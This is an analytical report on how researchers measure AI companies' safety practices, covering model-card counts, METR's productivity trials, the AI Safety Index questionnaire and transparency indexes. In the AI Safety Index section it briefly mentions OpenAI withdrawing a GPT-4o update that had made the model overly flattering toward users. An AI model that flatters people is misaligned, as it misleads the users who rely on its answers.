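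Among the 100 most-downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a statement that third parties who use the model are responsible for reducing its risks, compared with 11.6% across all model cards. A disclaimer of this kind does not show that the developer tested anything.

Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 matched a template that model-building software inserts automatically. A person may have written the section in the other 97 cards, or 0.3% of all cards. The template text still has some value, because the software can add its own emissions estimate, which may be more accurate than a developer's guess.

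The researchers also ran an experiment to see whether better cards increased downloads. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had short cards or none, taking about 40 minutes for each. Downloads rose 29% in one batch of 16 models, but there was no clear effect in the other 26. The time taken matters more for judging safety practices. A full card can be weak evidence of them, because someone can expand an almost empty card to nearly 600 words in 40 minutes without any change in how the model was built or tested.

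### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Later studies report very different figures. *AI Transparency Atlas* (December 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and performance, about 60% covered unsuitable uses, and only about 20% covered how to interpret the model's behavior.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models as of January 2026. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the trained numbers that let other people run the model, but usually not the training code or data. All but two of the models had a model card, and 75.2% had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy.

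Much of the safety material was too vague to check. Cards often warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how the developer had tested it, what failures had occurred or what kind of attack made them more likely. Just over half of the models (256) had documentation with a keyword related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, but the keyword could have come from either a test result or a passing warning.

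Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of safety-related keywords in its documentation. The developer mattered much more. Meta and Google used more of these terms than Alibaba did for its Qwen models. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2024 finding that popular models had fuller cards, because the earlier study compared the top 100 models with everything else on the site, while Chae and colleagues looked only at differences within the top 500, all of which are popular.

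The largest recent count, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), is much less favorable. It collected records of 2.9 million Hugging Face models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. It then used a tool that turns a repository's contents into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of facts about a model and its origins. The tool found technical limitations for 16.7% of the models, a safety-risk assessment for 9.8% and energy use for 0.02%. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 (0.22%) had one that was more than a placeholder, so checking only whether the field was filled would have made documentation look almost perfect.

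Some of the tool's results are hard to believe. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched 18 popular model cards for keywords and found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. One of those 12, the card for the image generator Stable Diffusion, explicitly covers intended use. The tool therefore almost certainly failed to extract the information. Erfan and colleagues checked 100 records by hand against the tool's own score reports, which could reveal copying errors but not whether the tool had misread a model card.

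| Sample | What researchers counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32,111 cards, 2022 | Limitations section | 17.4% |
| 100 cards, 2025 study | Unsuitable uses | about 60% |
| 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, 2026 | Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |
| 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 study | Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| 18 popular cards, 2026 study | Intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | 67% |

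These figures do not show whether documentation has improved. The 75.2% and the 9.8% are from the same year but differ because the researchers studied different models and counted different things. The 16.7% for technical limitations in 2026 is close to the 17.4% from 2022, but the two studies also used different methods, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The safest conclusion is that most widely used models now come with some text about safety, and most less popular ones do not.

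Another pattern in the large study is more informative because the models were all measured with the same tool. Among models whose repositories listed a license, a dataset and a research paper, 28.6% had a safety-risk assessment, compared with 1.3% of models with none of the three. Developers who document one thing tend to document others, so a missing safety section may reflect a general lack of documentation more than a decision to hide something.

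However, some omissions are selective. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites interviews in which developers chose which ethical issues to document. It also describes a study of 256 model cards in which the most common ethical themes included risky model behavior, intended uses and ways to reduce risk.

### Empty sections, copied sections and private code

A team can run a safety test and still leave that section of its model card empty. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 teams run a safety test. Suppose half of those 40 describe it in their model cards and no other team claims to have run it. Then 20 cards will mention the test, and 20 of the 80 that don't will belong to teams that ran it. The estimate would be 56% from a survey of all the teams and 20% from the model cards, while the true figure is 40%. Surveys and repositories can therefore err in opposite directions,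 though in practice some teams will also document tests they never ran.

Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither the model cards nor the licenses refer to it, so anyone who read only the model cards would wrongly conclude that Alibaba had no policy. Chae and colleagues left the policy out of their count for the same reason. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so counting the policy would have raised the share of models with one from 21.2% to about 40%. The exclusion is defensible because a policy that users never see will have little effect on them, and Qwen's licenses are so permissive that the policy may not be legally binding.

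A completed section of a model card can also mislead. Many of the best-documented models in the 2026 count were redistributed or compressed versions of well-known ones, such as Meta's Llama. If their publishers copied the original card, each copy adds to the number of documented models without anyone having tested the new version. Compression can change how a model behaves, so the original results may no longer apply. Language models can now write model cards too, so a long, fluent card is even weaker evidence of effort.

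Repository studies are weakest on the developers whose safety work matters most, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the code behind their leading models private. Outsiders cannot search that code for tests and have to start from the companies' own system cards. Even an open-weight release usually leaves out the code and data that would show how the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. These studies therefore mostly describe smaller developers and the open part of the industry.

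### When developers misjudge their own work

A researcher with full access to someone's work may find that the person's honest account of it is wrong. The clearest evidence concerns speed, not safety, and comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

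Each programmer listed real tasks from a project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. They usually recorded their screens as they worked, and afterward noted how long the task had taken. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

Before the study, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that the reduction had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

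The programmers were probably not being dishonest. They had made similar forecasts before starting, and outside experts were even further off, although METR had offered the experts money for accurate answers. Economists predicted that AI would reduce the time by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Some programmers said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work, but METR found the evidence for this unclear.

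The programmers were much better at judging individual tasks. Their forecasts of how long a task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They knew which tasks were long, but they misjudged the difference AI made because that required a comparison with work they had not done. Similarly, an engineer may report accurately that she reviewed a piece of code last week but have little idea how many bugs the company's review process prevents.

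Both figures in the trial came from the programmers' own reports. METR calculated the 19% slowdown from the times they reported for each task, while the 20% was their overall impression afterward. METR could check some of the reported times against screen recordings. It also adjusted for difficulty, because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. Without that adjustment, the slowdown would have been 34%.

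### What METR has published since

The 19% figure comes from experts using early-2025 tools on large projects they knew well, so it is not a good estimate of the effect of current AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports on a second METR experiment, which began in August 2025. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten programmers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero.

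METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant described holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Nonresponse bias can therefore affect experiments as well as surveys, and here it can come from withheld tasks as well as from people who decline to take part.

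Work logs can be studied without asking anyone to agree to random assignment. METR (2026) used a month of records from seven staff members who used an AI coding tool, and had a language model estimate how long the work would have taken without the tool. The records left out everything the staff did without AI, so the method probably exaggerated the overall benefit. The researcher had also checked the language model's estimates against only 34 known task times.

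The newest design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot measured the improvement from one model to the other, but not how much faster either group was than people without AI.

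### Matching answers to the same person's work

METR's trial is unusual because it collected estimates and measurements from the same people. METR (2026) knew of no other productivity study that had combined a survey with a field experiment in this way. It surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

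METR also checked some of the survey answers against public work. Seven people had claimed in at least two answers that AI made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR found public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two people are far too few to estimate an error rate, and METR had picked out the most extreme answers.

None of the model-card studies asked developers what safety tests they had run and then checked their repositories for those tests. The survey of contributors to 85 public machine-learning projects would be a natural starting point, but researchers would need to know which account belongs to which respondent. Respondents would then lose their anonymity, and people who expect someone to check their code may answer more carefully or not at all.

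## The AI Safety Index questionnaire sent to companies

Public repositories contain little about frontier developers' safety work, and anonymous surveys rarely reach their staff. The Future of Life Institute questions companies directly and publishes their answers under their names as part of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies on safety. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic risks from AI.

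### How the institute made the index

The Summer 2026 edition came out in July and covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a model before release. They fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Most of the evidence came from the companies' own publications, and some came from journalists and benchmark tests.

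The institute emailed the companies a questionnaire on April 20 to fill gaps in the public record. It has 34 questions, although the index's methodology section gives the number as 35. Sixteen concern whistleblowing, six concern testing by outsiders before release, three concern internal deployment (a company's own use of a model), and nine concern safety practices, frameworks and teams. Most are multiple choice, often with space for an explanation. Companies could skip any question, and the institute told them it planned to publish every response in full.

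Seven experts then graded the companies from A to F on the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

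### Three questions and five sets of answers

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned the questionnaire. One question was whether independent organizations had tested the company's most capable public model for dangerous capabilities before its release. Another was whether those tests finished before or after many of the company's teams had access to the model for normal use. A third was how fully the company had implemented its safety framework.

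| Company | Outside tests before release | Finished before broad internal use | Safety framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | No answer | Substantially implemented |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | No answer | Fully implemented |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Implementation in progress |
| Z.ai | No | Does not apply | None published |

The answers about outside tests are the easiest to check, because companies that said "yes" had to name the testers. Anyone can ask those organizations or look for their reports. OpenAI volunteered that METR had received early access to its GPT-5.5 model but had chosen not to evaluate it directly. Anthropic listed only cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, although its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 also describes the institute's tests for misaligned behavior. A brief answer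 can therefore understate a company's safety work.

The testers' findings are harder to check. OpenAI requires testers to get its approval before they publish pre-release test results. Google DeepMind publishes its own summary of the testers' findings and has the final say over what it includes. The question also covers only publicly deployed models, so Anthropic answered about Opus 4.7 rather than the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, whose release it had restricted.

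Outsiders have almost no way to check the answers about internal use. A tester knows when its work ended, but not how many of the company's staff were already using the model. OpenAI's answer is fairly credible because it was unflattering. The institute responded by advising the company to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not answer and received no such advice. A company that notices this may leave the question blank next time. Meta's answer is flattering, so it needs more support. The institute seems to have overlooked it, since its summary describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose the timing.

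The answers about safety frameworks are partly checkable, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework and the public reports it promises. Most other measures are internal, and the companies may have interpreted the answer options differently. Google DeepMind said it had implemented everything required by "the policy and the risks we have detected", which appears to exclude safeguards against risks it has not yet detected. Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", which required a list of what was missing, but neither company's published answer includes one. OpenAI answered "in progress", which could mean that it has done less than the others or that it applied a stricter standard.

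### When an explanation changes the answer

Some answers are more informative when read with the company's explanation. The institute asked whether each company had released the same version of its model that went through the final safety evaluations. Google DeepMind chose the option for companies that had modified the model further but had described all the changes in its documentation. It then explained that the changes were "very minor" and that the model card summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro had not mentioned them, but argued that a fuller report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro met the requirement. A reader who saw only the chosen option would think the new model's documentation described the changes.

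Another question concerned emergency response. Z.ai ticked all five options but gave no examples. The options included a successful test within the past year of its ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, a live emergency drill and a round-the-clock duty roster. OpenAI ticked none and described its arrangements in its own words. It cited its withdrawal of an update that had made GPT-4o overly flattering, which users could see happen. OpenAI therefore gave better evidence for one of the measures, although Z.ai reported more of them.

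The published record also contains errors that the companies did not make. The grading sheet given to the experts lists Google DeepMind's framework as still being implemented, although the company answered that implementation was complete, and the institute does not explain the difference. In the published table of responses, OpenAI's answer about model versions repeats Google DeepMind's text, including the reference to Google's 3.1 Pro model. An apparent gap between what a company reports and what it does could therefore be a copying mistake.

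### Which testers count as independent

The 2026 questionnaire was the first to ask companies about each outside tester's financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence on the company. Reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, had complained that outside testers were not truly independent, and had criticized Google DeepMind for choosing its testers selectively and paying them. The institute says the new question lets it record all outside testing while judging independence separately. Under a single yes-or-no question, tests by a paid contractor and by a government institute could both count as a "yes".

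Google DeepMind said it pays its testers, never makes payment conditional on their conclusions, and checks their independence in advance. OpenAI listed three organizations as having no financial ties to it: METR, the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR had not tested GPT-5.5 directly, so the two government bodies were the only testers of that model on this list. Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio had also tested GPT-5.5, but OpenAI listed them only as having no governance ties. Anthropic and Meta did not specify their testers' ties.

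The new question left some ambiguity because the institute never defined a financial tie. The earlier question about outside tests still described an independent organization as one with "no financial/governance ties" to the company. If a fee is a financial tie, Google DeepMind's "yes" does not fit that description. OpenAI gives testers free use of its models but does not consider this a financial incentive. It also listed the UK institute as having no financial ties, although it has committed $7.5 million to a research fund that the UK institute created. That money is for outside researchers, so OpenAI's answer may be reasonable, but other companies could define a financial tie differently.

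Meta's answer is more problematic because the first outside tester it named was Scale AI, in which Meta had bought a 49% stake in 2025. Starting in 2028, a new Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire outside auditors every year. Developers may pay the auditors a fee that does not depend on the result, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Although the law covers audits of safety frameworks, not tests of models, the same standard applied to tests would allow ordinary fees but disqualify Scale AI as an outside tester for Meta.

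### The four companies that did not answer

xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the questionnaire. Every company that answered scored higher than every company that did not.

| Company | Answered, 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Answered, 2025 | Score, December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | Yes | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | Yes | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | Yes | 2.08 |
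| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | No | 1.10 |
| Z.ai | Yes | 0.88 | Yes | 1.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | No | 0.98 |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | Yes | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | No | 1.02 |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | Not included | Not included |

The average score in July was 1.83 for companies that answered the questionnaire and 0.58 for those that did not. The five that answered were also the five highest scorers, which would happen only once in 126 times if answering had nothing to do with scores. The December edition had the same pattern, though Z.ai, the lowest scorer to answer, was only 0.02 points ahead of Meta, which had not answered.

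Answering the questionnaire can itself raise a company's score, so the 1.25-point gap between the two averages does not show that safer companies are more willing to answer. Returning the questionnaire is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If the experts weighted those ten equally, and answering changed a company's grade on that indicator from an F to an A, it would add 0.4 points to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score. The overall increase is small compared with the gap between the averages, but more than enough to reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were 0.01 points apart.

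Answering the questionnaire also gives the institute evidence that may not be public. The institute rated whistleblowing policies on 29 points, each from 0 to 10, and gave a 0 wherever it found no information. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, but it scored 5.6 on average because it had described its policy in the questionnaire. A company that doesn't disclose its policy can therefore score the same as one that has none. Scores can also rest on old answers. xAI's score of 1.0 is based on its response to the previous edition, and Google DeepMind skipped the whistleblowing section this time, reporting no changes since that edition.

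Two companies changed whether they answered, but the changes in their scores cannot show how much answering affected them. Meta answered for the first time in two editions, and its score rose by 0.22. Its answers may have helped, but it had also published more about its framework and tests. xAI stopped answering, and its score fell by 0.52, but DeepSeek's fell by 0.55 even though it did not answer either time. Both companies' grades for information sharing fell by a full letter.

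Missing answers also limit what anyone can conclude about the nine companies as a group. If *y* of *N* companies report a practice, *m* give no answer, and every answer is truthful, the share that follow the practice is between *y*/*N* (if none of the *m* companies do) and (*y* + *m*)/*N* (if all of them do).

| Practice | Yes | No | Unknown | Possible share of the nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
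| Any practice that all five respondents report | 5 | 0 | 4 | 56% to 100% |
| Outside tests before release | 4 | 1 | 4 | 44% to 89% |
| Outside tests finished before broad internal use | 1 | 2 | 6 | 11% to 78% |

Even if all five companies give the same answer and are honest, the range is 44 percentage points wide. The range in the last row is wider because Anthropic and Google DeepMind skipped that question. That row counts Z.ai as a "no" because the company had commissioned no outside tests. If some "yes" answers are false, the true share could fall below these ranges.

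When outsiders can observe a practice, they can determine the exact share of companies that follow it. Five of the nine companies have published a safety framework, including xAI, which did not answer the questionnaire. For private practices, the true share is probably nearer the bottom of the range, because a company with good practices to report has more reason to answer. But a company might also not answer because it lacks the staff to fill in the form or distrusts the institute.

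Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, sees rising participation as a good sign. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, he recalled that there had been almost no interest at first and said that the companies' participation "shows that they care". That may be true, but they could also be participating because they have learned that not answering lowers their scores.

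### Meta's whistleblowing policy and its former employee

Meta's policy scored 4.7 out of 10, not far behind Anthropic's 5.7, Google DeepMind's 5.6 and OpenAI's 5.4. It received full marks for listing forbidden kinds of retaliation and for protecting staff who report violations of the company's safety framework. Meta shares the policy only with its personnel. The institute relied on Meta's answers and public harassment policy.

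The experts also considered how Meta had treated people who spoke out. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote a memoir, *Careless People*. Meta began arbitration, claiming she had broken a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. An emergency ruling forbade her to promote the book or disparage the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. The institute concluded that Meta's policy scores were "reasonable but undermined" by this enforcement and other suppression of dissent. Meta received a D+ for governance.

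The case does not show that Meta lied about its policy, because a policy can protect employees who report concerns internally or to a regulator while a separate agreement restricts what a former employee says in public. OpenAI's exit agreements raised a similar problem. Someone deciding whether to speak out has to consider both documents, and seeing a former colleague face large fines may influence them more than the policy does.

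One of the 29 ratings pointed to this weakness. It measured whether companies state that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. Meta scored 0, compared with 9 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind and 7 for OpenAI. A 0 can mean that the institute found no information, so it does not prove that Meta lacks such an exception. But an employee could not find a public statement of one either, and the average of 4.7 does not show the gap.

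The questionnaire could have provided a more direct comparison. One question was whether a company's agreements contain clauses that might deter current or former employees from disclosing safety concerns. OpenAI said it had confidentiality clauses that could limit some public disclosures, with exceptions for internal reports and regulators. One other company answered that it had no such restrictions. That answer is printed in Anthropic's column, but the same column describes Meta's policy elsewhere in the section, so it is unclear which of the two companies gave the answer.

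### Unverified claims and disputed grades

The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". It calls this a significant limitation given the stakes. It also says it has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor safety work, because companies control what they disclose. Other indexes built on public disclosure have the same problem.

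The institute nevertheless concluded that stated commitments from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", because their leaders' reassuring public statements diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Lobbying and business decisions are partly public, so the institute could make this comparison without access to the companies. But the comparison does not fully support the conclusion, because a company that opposes a safety law may still run every test it reports, and the institute did not compare reported tests with internal records.

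The grades are open to dispute. Axios noted that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several graders, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, share its concerns. Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous" on the web page for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute says it chose the graders for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but graders without financial conflicts can still have strong views.

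Those views could make graders stricter with every company, which would change the grades but not necessarily the ranking. They could also affect the choice of indicators, which can change the ranking too. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company could have excellent safety practices and still reject the ban, so this indicator partly measures agreement with a campaign. Readers who object can at least regrade the companies, because the institute publishes the evidence its experts received.

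Mistral objected that the approach penalizes companies that release open-weight models. It told Axios that its customers can build in the safety controls they need and that open models allow independent scrutiny. The objection is reasonable for indicators that assume the developer controls how people use a model, but the institute recognizes that open weights give researchers deep access. Openness alone also does not explain why Mistral came last, because Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek release open-weight models too and all scored higher.

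The index changed between December and July, which makes it hard to treat the scores as a trend. The institute added Mistral and two indicators, one on serious safety incidents and one on military use of AI. Two experts left the panel of eight and one joined. Of the eight companies in both editions, all but Meta scored lower in July. Some of them may have become less safe, but the changes in questions and graders could also have lowered their scores.

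## Scoring companies on what they publish

Instead of sending companies a questionnaire, researchers can score the documents that companies have already published. This lets them include companies that would refuse to answer questions, but they then have to decide what to conclude when a company has published nothing on a subject.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Unlike the 2026 accord, the 2023 commitments included no way to monitor whether companies kept them. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly.

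Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to judge all 16 companies from their public documents. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then searched for blog posts, technical reports, model cards and policies the companies had published by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks and journalism. A company scored one on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

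| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-team models, internally and externally | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 50% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Help people identify AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
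| Help address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The results section of the published paper reports an average of 53.3%, though figures in different versions and abstracts range from 52% to 54%.

Points can be as hard to interpret as zeros. The 92% for identifying AI-generated content is high partly because half of the companies had no flagship model that produced audio or images, and the researchers gave nearly all of them a pass by default. Scale AI earned four of its 11 points this way. Excluding those four indicators would lower its score from 37% to 27%. Meta earned the child-protection point for partnering with two child-safety organizations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

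The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on AI safety. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership earned a company two of the 30 points because the researchers accepted it as evidence of sharing information about risks, although outsiders can't see what members tell one another. Those two points account for up to 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups.

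### What a zero for weight security means

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. The three indicators for this commitment were whether a company had security controls specifically for its weights, a program to detect insider threats, and a rule limiting access to staff who need it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each, and Google and Amazon earned one. The other 11 companies scored zero.

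Even this count depends on a judgment about which companies belong on the list. In the study's appendix, Palantir passes all three indicators because it does not appear to develop frontier models, but in the headline result it scores zero. The published paper includes both averages: 17% if Palantir fails and 22.9% if it passes.

The appendix also gives a reason for each score. Leaving out Palantir, there are 37 zeros on weight security. For about two-thirds of them, the researchers found nothing relevant, and for the rest, the company had described something close. IBM and Nvidia sell related security services to clients but did not clearly say they use them for their own models. Meta had announced plans to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it had started. Cohere says it limits access to "cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools" to employees who need it, but the researchers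 rejected this statement because it does not mention weights. Yet they gave Google the point for a similar statement, and their explanation for that score does not mention weights either.

A zero could mean that a company leaves its weights unprotected, that it protects them and has good reason to keep the details secret, or that it has never described what it does. All of these companies have valuable software to guard, so each probably has some protection. The more realistic worry is that the protection is too weak to stop a determined thief or a dishonest employee, and a public statement would not settle that. Meta and Stability AI also have less to protect, since they publish the weights of their flagship models and need security mainly before release.

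How much silence reveals depends on how often companies that follow a practice say so. Let *p* be the share of companies that follow it and *d* the share of those that publish the fact, and assume that nobody claims it falsely. The chance that a silent company follows the practice is then

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose 80% of companies protect their model weights well. If only a quarter of those companies describe their protections publicly, a company that doesn't still has a 75% chance of being well protected. If 95% of them do, the chance falls to about 17%.

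For weight security, *d* is probably low, because details can help attackers and few customers ask for them. It is probably much higher for bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, because a secret bounty would attract few reports. Eight companies scored zero for rewarding such reports, and those zeros are stronger evidence of a missing practice than the 11 zeros for weight security. They are still not conclusive. Cohere had an invitation-only bounty but got no point because it had published too little about it.

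### Whether silence should count as failure

Wang and colleagues give several reasons for scoring silence as zero. The companies made their commitments publicly, many have endorsed transparency, and the commitments were meant partly to earn public trust. Using only the companies' own disclosures also treats them equally, since each can raise its score by publishing more. At least one company met each of the three weight-security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

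The researchers also show why outsiders should check a company's claims about itself. Salesforce cited its bug bounty as evidence that it encouraged outsiders to find flaws, but did not say that the bounty covered its AI systems. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted this only as public reporting. If vague claims earned full credit, companies would have little reason to provide evidence.

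The main objection is that most of the commitments were promises to do something, not to publish proof of it, so a company that protected its model weights and said nothing still kept its promise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that companies may lack the authority to reveal what they have shared with governments or other firms. They also acknowledge that a search can miss documents that companies have taken offline or buried deep in their websites.

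Amazon's zero for external red teaming illustrates the problem. The appendix records "No relevant evidence found," but further down the same table, under the reporting of test results, it notes that Amazon reports using external red teaming. Amazon's description may have been too brief to earn the point, since the criteria required an account of what the outside team did, but a reader who saw only the first entry would wrongly conclude that Amazon had published nothing on the subject.

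Scoring silence as zero is reasonable if the aim is to press companies for evidence, but it is a poor way to estimate how many keep their promises. Wang and colleagues describe "systemically poor performance" on weight security, but their evidence shows poor disclosure. The approach is also lopsided, because a company fails if it says nothing about a relevant practice but usually passes if the practice does not apply to it.

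### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this problem by scoring companies only on what they disclose. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that people can adapt to many uses. The index's 100 indicators cover subjects from training data and energy use to outside risk tests and whistleblower protection. Because the index measures disclosure, zero is an accurate score for a company that discloses nothing.

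For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven prepared their own reports: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers used public information to prepare reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, then gave every company a chance to respond to its initial scores.

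The average score was about 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The ranking differs greatly from the one for the White House commitments, where IBM scored only 53.3% and the members of the Frontier Model Forum led. In the transparency index, the five Forum members included all ranked in the middle. Neither ranking shows which company is safest, and the two projects asked different questions at different times. IBM had also filled in a form designed for the index.

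As in the AI Safety Index, companies that took part scored considerably higher on average, though there were exceptions. Anthropic did not submit a report but disclosed almost everything OpenAI disclosed, and more.

Some companies explained why they declined to take part. One did not consider itself an AI developer, another thought this type of transparency was inappropriate for a company that mainly serves businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. These reasons may be excuses, and none reveals much about the company's practices.

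To test how much human searchers miss, the researchers also had an AI agent look for the same information on the six companies without their own reports. On average, the agent found relevant information that the human team had overlooked for 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed information that the team had found for eight. The extra material would not always have earned a point, and people still had to reject irrelevant results. Still, "no evidence found" sometimes means that the searchers missed relevant information the company had published.

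### Comparing the 2024 and 2025 scores

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* presents this as a drop in transparency, but notes that the criteria had changed. Of the 100 indicators used in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones and only nine stayed the same.

Many scoring criteria became stricter in 2025. In 2024, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to improve. It also had to publish the code and prompts to get credit for tests that outsiders could reproduce. Other changes made points easier to earn. Companies had to name only their five largest sources of each type of training data, and could earn credit for information they lacked if they named the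 supplier that held it.

The sample also changed. In 2024, all 14 companies submitted their own reports. In 2025, almost half of the 13 did not, and the new companies included xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The averages alone can't show how much of the 18-point fall came from stricter questions, different companies, fewer self-prepared reports or any real decline in openness.

Comparing the same companies across both years removes one source of error. Amazon's score fell by 2 points, Anthropic's by 5, Google's by 6, OpenAI's by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. Mistral's fall is hard to interpret because the company prepared its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta prepared its own both times and still dropped from 60 to 31. Stricter criteria probably don't explain all of Meta's fall, since Amazon faced the same new questions and its score barely changed, but they may have affected some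 companies more than others.

The clearest evidence of a decline is when a company withholds information that it disclosed the year before. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model. In 2025 it published none of these, although it was still one of the three highest scorers. Comparing only the nine unchanged indicators would be fairer than comparing total scores, but nine indicators are too few to represent a company's overall transparency.

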